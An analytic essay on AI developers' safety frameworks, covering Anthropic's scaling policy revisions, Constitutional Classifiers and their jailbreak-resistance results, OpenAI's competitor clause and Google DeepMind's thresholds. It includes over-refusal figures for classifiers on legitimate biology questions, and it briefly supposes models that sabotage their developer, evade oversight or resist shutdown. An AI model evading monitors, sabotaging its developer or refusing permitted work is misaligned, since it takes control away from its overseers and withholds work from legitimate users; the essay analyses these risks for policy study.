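Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on October 15, 2024, version 2.1 on March 31, 2025, and version 2.2 on May 14, 2025. The table shows four changes made in the first two revisions, along with the reasons given in Anthropic's changelog.

| Subject | 2023 rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Triggers ASL-3 | A checkpoint that leads to more tests and faster preparation (2.0) | The ability, at the level first chosen, would not call for ASL-3 |
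| Tests | Specific tests, set in advance | An overall case that the model is far enough below the threshold (2.0) | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| Longest interval between tests | Three months | Six months of accumulated improvements (2.0) | Frequent deadlines crowded out thorough testing |
| Next safety level | Defined before Anthropic trains models at the current one | A review of all thresholds at each upgrade of the safeguards (2.1) | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels |

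The new approach to testing made the policy stricter in one respect by putting the burden of proof on Anthropic. Under the old rule, the company could continue until a test result crossed a threshold. But an overall case depends more on the assessor's judgement. An outside critic complained in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the procedure amounted to little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and suggested strong third-party audits.

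With version 2.0, Anthropic also disclosed four lapses from its first year under the policy. It finished a round of tests three days late, replaced the specified tests of autonomy without amending the policy, omitted some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one field did not design its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. Its response to three of the lapses included changing the rule. It lengthened the testing interval, clarified the wording about the tests, and dropped the fixed margin. The lapses were small, but they show how easily a developer that controls both its rules and its practice can change the rules to fit the practice.

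Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 in advance drew further criticism. On the day the company released its first model under ASL-3, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that it had never published the detailed ASL-4 warning tests it promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but noted that the thresholds were only general descriptions. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its promises at any time, because changes need the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure may slow changes, but nobody outside Anthropic's own governance can block them.

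### Claude Opus 4 and the uncertain threshold

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the CBRN threshold that ASL-2 safeguards were sufficient. But the model had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold soon. It decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next leading model whether or not it had established that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and expected to need practice running them.

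Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks. It was stronger on tasks about acquiring viruses, behaved in more worrying ways when experts probed it, and was better at using tools and completing long tasks. Some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Lovely reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that someone might try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu with the model's help, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, improved less, and Anthropic kept it under ASL-2.

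None of this proved that Opus 4 could give a novice significant help with a real weapon. Anthropic was still evaluating the model when it released it on May 22, 2025, and reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if the results were reassuring. The company called the decision precautionary, but releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2 would have broken its revised policy because it could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3. Under the 2023 wording, with its fixed tests, Anthropic might have had more room to argue that the model had not reached the threshold.

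### How the Constitutional Classifiers work

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, language models that monitor another model's conversations. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that classes uses as prohibited, clearly permissible, or possibly legitimate but relevant to the danger. It generated artificial requests and answers for each category, then trained the classifiers on them to block harmful exchanges and allow the rest. The classifiers check both the user's requests and the model's answers in real time. An October 2024 plan that Anthropic published describes how to avoid a long wait by updating the classifier's score as the model writes, rather than after the answer is complete.

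The classifiers target "universal" jailbreaks, methods that work on most questions in a field. Anthropic and the biosecurity experts it consulted thought a novice would need the model's help dozens of times over weeks or months, so a trick that extracted one answer would not be enough. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

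Anthropic backed up the classifiers with several other defences. Slower and more powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 to people who find universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. When it learns of one, it can generate many variations and train a new classifier on them. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some biologists, can apply for an exemption.

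The policy required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interpreted this as putting significant obstacles on the likeliest paths to harm, and acknowledged that others might read it more strictly. Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. So the company had discretion over what counted as an adequate safeguard as well as whether a model had reached the threshold.

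The test results were good, though much of the evidence came from earlier classifiers. In a public challenge about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the defences on the first of eight questions, but only four managed all eight. Anthropic estimated that those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. The answers they obtained were usually less detailed than an unguarded model's, partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass. The classifiers Anthropic prepared for release blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 attempts that used known tricks to disguise 25 harmful biology questions. Known tricks are an easier test than new ones, and through its reward programme Anthropic found and fixed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks.

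### What the classifiers cost

The drawbacks of running classifiers are part of the developer's payoff. The developer pays for extra computation on every conversation the classifiers screen, and annoys customers whenever a classifier blocks a harmless request.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the early version of the classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It also raised the share of ordinary requests the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more request in 260.

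Anthropic published no such number for the version that protected Opus 4 and described the extra computation only as "moderate". To limit this computation, it had chosen smaller classifiers than the ones in the public challenge, and it had also aimed for fewer mistaken refusals. Anthropic warned that the deployed system might therefore be less robust than the earlier results implied.

Anthropic researchers reduced the overhead further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A lightweight classifier screened all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to one that needed more computation. The system refused 0.05 percent of production traffic and used one-fortieth of the computation of the simpler baseline design.

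The burden on biologists is heavier than these averages indicate. When Anthropic tested its method of retraining classifiers on newly found jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, but the rate of mistaken refusals on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce these refusals. A developer with many life scientists among its customers would lose more from such a system than one that mostly sells help with programming.

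### Security and the May 14 amendment

The other half of ASL-3 was protection for the model weights, for which Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. To access the weights, employees must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Company computers run only approved software. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, copying them out would take a thief a long time, giving Anthropic a chance to notice and stop the transfer. This control was still preliminary when Opus 4 came out. The standard anticipated that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2 percent, including people in "security-adjacent" roles.

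Eight days earlier, version 2.2 had changed which thieves the standard covered, in what Anthropic called a "minor revision" to a footnote. Previously, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated insiders", a term that covered anyone who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic still had to protect the weights from its other employees, criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies.

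Anthropic's reason was that theft by insiders contributed little to the dangers that ASL-3 addressed. The CBRN threshold concerns large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them from the security standard would hardly affect the risk. ASL-3 security was also due to apply to models able to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic said the main danger from such a model was that it would sabotage the company from within, which wouldn't require theft.

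Critics suspected that Anthropic had changed the rule to fit the safeguards it had ready. Anthropic had no obvious need to relax the standard a week before switching on the safeguards if they already met it. If they fell short, the company may have been in breach before May 14, because the standard applied as soon as it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed it. The public documents do not show whether there was a breach, since Anthropic may have used stricter temporary measures in the meantime or made its judgement about the model after the amendment.

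Critics also doubted Anthropic's reasoning about threats. Outside attackers often take over an employee's account, so a company that does not defend against its privileged employees may be more exposed to criminals too. A stolen model could spread widely even if the original thief had no interest in weapons. A model that can do AI research would also be valuable to a less careful competitor or a hostile government. Anthropic acknowledges in its activation report that stolen weights could give attackers the persistent, unmonitored access that its threat model requires. It considers this path unlikely, which is reasonable but depends partly on how good its security is.

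A later account by an Anthropic employee gives some support to both readings. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people had believed ASL-3 was supposed to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, while others had assumed a lower bar. Karnofsky thought the higher bar "would have been an unrealistic goal" in the time available. This suggests that the amendment brought the text closer to what Anthropic could achieve. It does not show that the stated reason was a pretext, since a safeguard can be both impractical and of little use against the danger in question.

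The meaning of "insider" caused another dispute that November. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka argued that spies at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could extract Claude's weights from their own data centres with a senior executive's support, and that Anthropic would therefore be breaking its policy, since the standard covers corporate espionage. Jason Clinton, a deputy security chief at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. Karnofsky said the May amendment put such attacks out of scope, because people with authorized access at a partner company also counted as insiders. Habryka estimated that this reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access, but said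 he would push for clearer wording. Habryka did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. The disagreement shows that, six months after the amendment, informed readers could not tell from the text which attackers the policy covered.

### Whether the threshold produced the safeguards

Anthropic said in 2026 that the policy had worked as an "internal forcing function" that made staff treat safeguards as launch requirements. In the most detailed account of how this happened, Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to resist jailbreaks. Many other teams then had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the products and keep them running cheaply, someone had to decide which customers deserved exemptions, and partners that sold access to Claude had to run the same protections. Most of these people had other priorities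 and their own opinions about the danger. The policy gave them a shared goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the different departments to keep the work on track. Karnofsky believes that without the policy or something very similar, Anthropic would not have become as resistant to these jailbreaks.

The order of events fits this account. Anthropic published its plans for the classifiers in October 2024, decided to use ASL-3 after the results for Sonnet 3.7, and had the system ready for Opus 4. But the evidence comes from the company and from a person who helped design such policies, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without a policy. Karnofsky's account is more persuasive because he also has doubts. He is unsure whether the classifiers deserved so much effort, and he worries that the security work concentrated on the model weights rather than on many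 smaller improvements that would have protected the company more generally.

This kind of influence needs only a small penalty, which Karnofsky compares to the embarrassment of missing a standard that a company has publicly associated with safety. That may be enough to decide between projects when many people inside the company already want to do the work. Stopping a company from releasing a valuable model would take much more pressure.

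ASL-3 did not test whether Anthropic would accept that larger loss. Nothing in its activation report suggests that Opus 4 had to wait for the safeguards, and the company switched them on when it launched the model. Anthropic later said it had met the standard "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It could follow its rule and release the model at the same time, so it never faced the situation in the earlier games where one developer holds while a rival races. The safeguards are evidence that Anthropic would accept a moderate expense and some annoyed customers, but they show much less about whether it would have given up months of revenue. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach the next level of security in the time likely to be available without a pause or something equally restrictive, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise to pause.

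Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI's came three months later and Google DeepMind's eight. The timing suggests that Anthropic's example had some effect, but it was not the only influence. Karnofsky and METR had been promoting the same idea during 2023, and Anthropic acknowledged drawing on policy proposals from Britain, the European Union and the United States. Some companies later added classifiers against biological weapons as well. By then Anthropic had shown that such a system could work and had published much of the method, which made it easier to follow. Anthropic's promise alone did not require any of these companies to give up a release.

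## OpenAI and Google DeepMind write rivals into their rules, 2025

Anthropic's first policy compared its models with a world that had no other advanced AI, so the company could not use a rival's weak safeguards to justify its own. But the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published on April 15, 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Google's Frontier Safety Framework also allows it to treat a release as less risky if rivals already offer similar models with weak safeguards.

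### The dangers OpenAI tracks

OpenAI sets thresholds for an ability only if it meets five criteria: tests can measure it, it could plausibly lead to harm, and that harm would be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI listed three fields that met all five.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help |
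| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months |

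The first version of the framework also covered persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and models able to survive and copy themselves. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the definition of severe harm and, in the company's view, needed society-wide solutions. It moved the other dangers to a list of "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. Nuclear weapons are hard to assess because much of the relevant information is classified.

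Critics disagreed about these changes. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that a company that prepares only for dangers it can name and measure will miss those it did not foresee. A very persuasive model might also convince people not to stop it, making the harm difficult to undo. Another review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, supported the removal of persuasion. It also welcomed the new rules on misaligned models inside the company, a danger the first version had covered in one sentence.

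One of the Critical thresholds for self-improvement may give warning too late to be useful. OpenAI's example is building a new generation of models in four weeks, down from an implied figure of about twenty weeks in 2024. Thezvi calculated that if OpenAI waits until this pace has lasted several months, it will have built at least three more generations before it recognises that it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI intends the other Critical test, a superhuman research scientist, to give earlier warning. The High threshold for self-improvement triggers only security controls, so OpenAI could sell access to a model that reaches it without adding safeguards against misuse or misalignment.

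The cybersecurity rule is stricter because a model at High also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the text was unclear about whether this requirement covered every such model or only those able to work independently for long periods. A dispute later arose over OpenAI's safeguards at this level.

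OpenAI would have to halt development of Critical models until it specified adequate safeguards for them. It had no such models in April 2025 and expected to revise the framework before it had any.

### From a test result to a decision

Before releasing a model that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or probing by outside experts. The group considers all the evidence, so a score above the pass mark does not by itself determine whether the model has crossed a threshold.

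If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the plausible ways the planned release could lead to severe harm. They choose safeguards for each and decide how to measure whether they work. A Safeguards Report sets out the results and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend releasing the model, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

Its standard is that the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework does not specify how small the remaining risk must be or how confident the group must be in its estimate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the phrase because it could describe the right standard for any level of danger, and so gives little indication of what High requires.

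The chief executive or a designee can reject the advisory group's recommendations. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. thezvi wanted the preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto, and concluded that under the rules the decision belonged to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The board can reverse a decision, but that power is hard to use; when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, he returned within days.

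Changes to OpenAI's framework go through the same process, in which the advisory group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes to the policy. OpenAI's chief executive therefore has more freedom to rewrite an inconvenient rule, although OpenAI's board could still intervene.

### The competitor clause

OpenAI's framework anticipates that another developer might release a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. This would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that field, but only if it meets three conditions:

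- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this claim.

The clause also applies when a rival has developed such a model but not released it, although that would be much harder for OpenAI to confirm. OpenAI's announcement of the new text, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only releases.

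When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The three conditions do not apply to this judgement, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without announcing that it had lowered its requirements. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may summarise or redact what it says about test results and safeguards.

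### Whether the clause encourages a race

The clause could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose safeguards were rated from 0 to 10 and OpenAI's were at 8. If a rival released an equally dangerous model with safeguards at 3, the third condition would allow OpenAI to lower its own to 4. If another rival then released one with safeguards at 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. The first condition should limit these reductions, but several developers could each judge their own reduction too small to matter and together raise the risk considerably.

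Two companies could each claim to be more protective than the other, because one may have better filters and the other better monitoring. Each could then use the other's cuts in safeguards to justify further ones. The third condition would prevent this only if safeguards could be ranked on a single scale, where just one company could be ahead. thezvi proposed that OpenAI should use the clause only if its model is no more capable than the rival's and its safeguards include everything the rival does and more, with a trusted third party to check.

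The argument for the clause is that OpenAI would face the same pressure without it, and could respond by rewriting the framework or deciding that weaker safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk after all. The clause commits OpenAI to admitting what it is doing. thezvi thought this would create good incentives if everyone agreed on what counted as dangerous, because OpenAI's admission would draw attention to the rival that had behaved irresponsibly. thezvi wanted OpenAI to name that rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also approved of the clause, partly because it might help OpenAI admit that its safeguards were inadequate. Neither reviewer trusted OpenAI to apply the clause faithfully, and thezvi warned that OpenAI could use it as an excuse when the rival's model was far less capable.

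If a rival published the weights of an equally dangerous model, an attacker could remove that model's safeguards and use it instead. OpenAI's stronger safeguards would then mostly inconvenience its legitimate customers. The clause is much harder to justify when the rival offers its model only through a service that it could still fix or withdraw.

### The clause as a conditional promise

A developer that promises to hold back only while a rival does can restrain the rival, because the rival knows that racing will bring a response. OpenAI's clause is a weak version of this promise. OpenAI says only that it "could" adjust its safeguards, so a rival cannot be sure of a response. OpenAI also cannot fully match a rival that lowers its safeguards, since it must remain more protective than the rival.

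The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters. There, a rival earned 3 if both developers held, 4 if it raced alone and 1 if both raced. A full response to its racing would therefore cost the rival 3. Suppose OpenAI responds with probability q, and its response costs the rival only a fraction s of that amount. By racing, the rival can expect

4 - 3qs.

The rival does better by holding back only if q, the probability that OpenAI responds, times s, the strength of that response relative to an all-out race, is greater than 1/3. If both are 0.5, the rival's expected payoff from racing is 3.25, so it will race. The condition that prevents a race to the bottom keeps s low, which protects the public if the rival races but gives the rival less reason to hold back.

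The clause protects OpenAI more than it restrains other developers. A developer fares worst when it keeps strong safeguards while a rival goes ahead without them, and the clause reduces that loss. OpenAI may therefore be more likely to keep this framework than one that required strong safeguards whatever its rivals did. But OpenAI does not promise in the clause to restore its stronger safeguards if the rival improves its own, so the rival would have little to gain by improving them.

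### Whether the framework guarantees anything

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed academic criticism of the framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They use affordance theory, which studies the actions an object makes possible for different people. Under their scheme, a provision can allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and only a demand makes the action unavoidable.

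Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework requires no evaluation of any risk. It prioritizes three areas, leaving 21 of the 24 types of risk in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue with low priority. The chief executive controls the resources for testing and makes the final decision. They also argue that the framework allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, "especially if other AI developers do so".

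Some of their points are weaker. They argue that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, because it removed that level from its framework and required no additional safeguards for it. But OpenAI used "medium" for models below High, and it stated in April 2025 that none of its models could yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology, even without safeguards. Coggins and colleagues also describe Altman as a co-leader of the board's safety committee, but OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that the committee would become independent, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair and without Altman.

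A defender of OpenAI could reply that any voluntary policy would fail the test Coggins and colleagues apply when they call the framework "nothing more than a PDF file", since every company policy is only a document. Even a law needs someone to enforce it. A better question might be what OpenAI would lose by ignoring the framework. The wording is also firmer than a request, since models at High "must have" sufficient safeguards before release. Because the framework does not fix a list of measures, OpenAI can replace a method that stops working.

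This reply shows that the framework could still influence OpenAI, but not that the text guarantees any particular safeguard. If the advisory group recommends against a release and the chief executive accepts the risk anyway, OpenAI has followed its own procedure. Critics could object, but they could not easily show that the company had broken a promise, so it would avoid much of the penalty for breaking one.

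### The first High designation in biology

In June 2025, OpenAI predicted that its upcoming models would reach the High threshold for biology and chemistry. It first applied the rules for that threshold to ChatGPT agent, released on July 17, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks on a virtual computer.

Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI's tests covered five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, and included questions about fixing laboratory problems. They also examined whether a model could use relevant tools, for example to order materials online, which is a greater concern with an agent that can act on websites than with a chatbot that only answers questions.

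OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used automated monitors to check conversations for biological content, and set up procedures for dealing with users who tried to misuse the model. These safeguards were running at launch, so the designation, which OpenAI announced the same day, did not stop the release. OpenAI did not need the competitor clause because it could sell the product while following its rule.

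The decision suggests that the framework had some influence, since OpenAI took on the burden of stronger safeguards before it had proof that the model needed them. But Anthropic had already shown that a company could release a leading model with such protections. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if its safeguards were not ready and a rival was about to overtake it.

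### Google's levels and safety cases

Google derives its Critical Capability Levels by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defining the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. The levels cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration or automation of AI research.

Google looks for these abilities with "early warning evaluations", which test a model on the specific scenarios behind each level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, set somewhat below the level, Google examines how close it is to the level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves stronger safeguards, but if Google decides the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, it may simply raise the alert threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was too cautious, but it also lets Google respond to a warning by changing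 the threshold that triggered it.

Google must produce a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. A safety case is an assessable argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. An internal body decides whether to accept it. For AI research, Google also requires a safety case before high-risk internal use, such as automating the development of new models. Google can make a small release to trusted testers without a full capability assessment if the internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable.

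In a safety case about misuse, Google may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk because another company already offers an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. Unlike OpenAI when it uses its competitor clause, Google does not have to announce that it has relied on this argument or remain more protective than the rival. Google's rules for deploying models that accelerate AI research do not list rivals' safeguards as a factor, perhaps because much of the danger from such models arises inside the company.

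### Safeguards that depend on the whole industry

Google states that some of its measures would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Security for model weights is an example, because a thief who fails to steal one company's model may be able to steal an equally dangerous one from a competitor.

Suppose three developers have such models, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its weights each year. The chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is 1 - 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If one developer reduces its own chance to 1 percent, the combined chance falls only to about 20 percent. If all three do so, it falls to about 3 percent. A developer that improves its security alone pays the full cost of doing so but removes less than a third of the risk that all three could remove together.

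Google calls the safety and security of advanced AI a "global public good", meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they help pay for it, so each developer is tempted to leave the expense to others. Google takes its recommended security levels from a scale by RAND, an American research institute, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. For a model that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, Google recommends level 4, but emphasises that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must adopt it.

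Google does not promise to reach that level alone. A model can also satisfy the framework if Google judges its security adequate for another reason, such as matching or exceeding the security of similar models. If two leading developers both followed this rule, each could justify matching the other's security, whether strong or weak, and the rule would give neither a reason to improve first. OpenAI's clause is stricter on this point because a company that uses it must stay more protective than its rival.

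### Versions 3.0 and 3.1

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new capability level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion, a similar danger, from its own framework five months earlier. Version 3.0 also extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities, and added protocols for models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down.

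Version 3.1 followed in April 2026 and introduced Tracked Capability Levels, thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. There is one for CBRN weapons and one for models that may be able to evade human oversight. A model that reaches one of these levels needs an assessment of the remaining risk, but not a safety case. Google also raised its recommended security for dangerous misuse to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

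*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the earlier thresholds and stronger security but noted that Google did not explain how significant harm from CBRN weapons differed from severe harm. The new governance section did not specify who could block a release or what would happen if internal teams disagreed. Google may involve outside experts but does not commit to when it will do so or what information they will receive. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether Google had judged a model safe or had relied on the weakness of its rivals' safeguards.

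### Gemini models near the thresholds

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used published research, case studies and expert surveys to assess how the model might contribute to a CBRN attack, and described the resulting estimates of harm as highly uncertain. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, the later Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level. Google kept its safeguards active. Under the framework, an alert calls for closer assessment and a response plan but does not by itself prevent a release.

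Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon. On September 30, 2026, it withheld the model from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026) and gave it first to selected cybersecurity defenders through its Fairwind Program. Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). The same ability could help an attacker, so limiting access gave defenders a chance to find and fix flaws first. The framework does not prescribe staged release, but it treats a small private release as less risky than a public one.

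Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. Google's first threshold for AI research requires progress to have already become substantially faster than in the past, so this finding suggests that Argon was below it. With this threshold, Google might recognise a dangerous acceleration only after it has begun.

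On October 28, four weeks after the restricted launch, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced what Google called its strongest model, with leading abilities in cybersecurity. Withholding Argon probably cost Google some revenue, but it did not stop the company from announcing a stronger model. A limit on release is much easier for a competitor to accept than a limit on development, and it gives rivals little assurance that the race has slowed.

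## Anthropic withdraws its unilateral promise to pause, February 2026

OpenAI and Google had made allowances in their frameworks for rivals with weak safeguards. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic went further and withdrew the central promise of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until safeguards had made the risk acceptable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic set out what it thought every leading developer should do, but wrote that it could not commit to doing all of it alone. It kept a duty to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

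### What replaced the promise

The new policy centers on a table that separates Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, from its recommendations for the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping novices with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
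| Helping expert teams with new types of chemical or biological weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| AI systems with the access and ability to carry out serious sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring, and on the overall risk | A strong argument that they will not make a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
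| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, monitoring of all critical AI development, tests for misalignment, and outside review | A strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, the developer's own staff and the models themselves |

The two columns differ most on automated research. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry standard for known weapons. For automated research, the industry standard would require controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass, and Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that level of safety on its own.

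In its industry recommendations, Anthropic asked for arguments because it had found lists of controls too rigid for models that do not exist yet. It acknowledged that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. Anthropic thought the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. It described these goals as "not hard commitments" but said it would openly grade itself against them. Anthropic thought the old policy had created useful internal pressure, which helped produce the ASL-3 safeguards, and it intended the Roadmap to keep that pressure. It said it would try not to weaken a goal simply because it could not meet it.

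Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. It must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose any notable departures from the practices in the previous report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require an outside review, but that it was already running trials of the process.

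Under the old rule, missing safeguards meant a pause. Under the new one, Anthropic usually has to explain why it is going ahead.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic called the difficulty a collective action problem, meaning that each developer acting alone cannot achieve what all of them could achieve together. Its argument has four premises:

- The risk to the world depends on what all the leading developers do.
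- If one developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.
- It is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, so a crossing does not persuade governments and rivals to act together.
- One company may be unable to build the safeguards that the highest thresholds require.

If all four are true, the old promise could have forced Anthropic into a long pause that nobody else joined and that made the world less safe.

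The premise that risk depends on every developer is most convincing for misuse, because someone blocked by Anthropic's classifiers can turn to an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The premise is less convincing for accidents that begin inside a company. If two developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent. If one stops, the chance falls to 10 percent, so a lone pause reduces the overall risk unless it nearly doubles the risk from the other developer.

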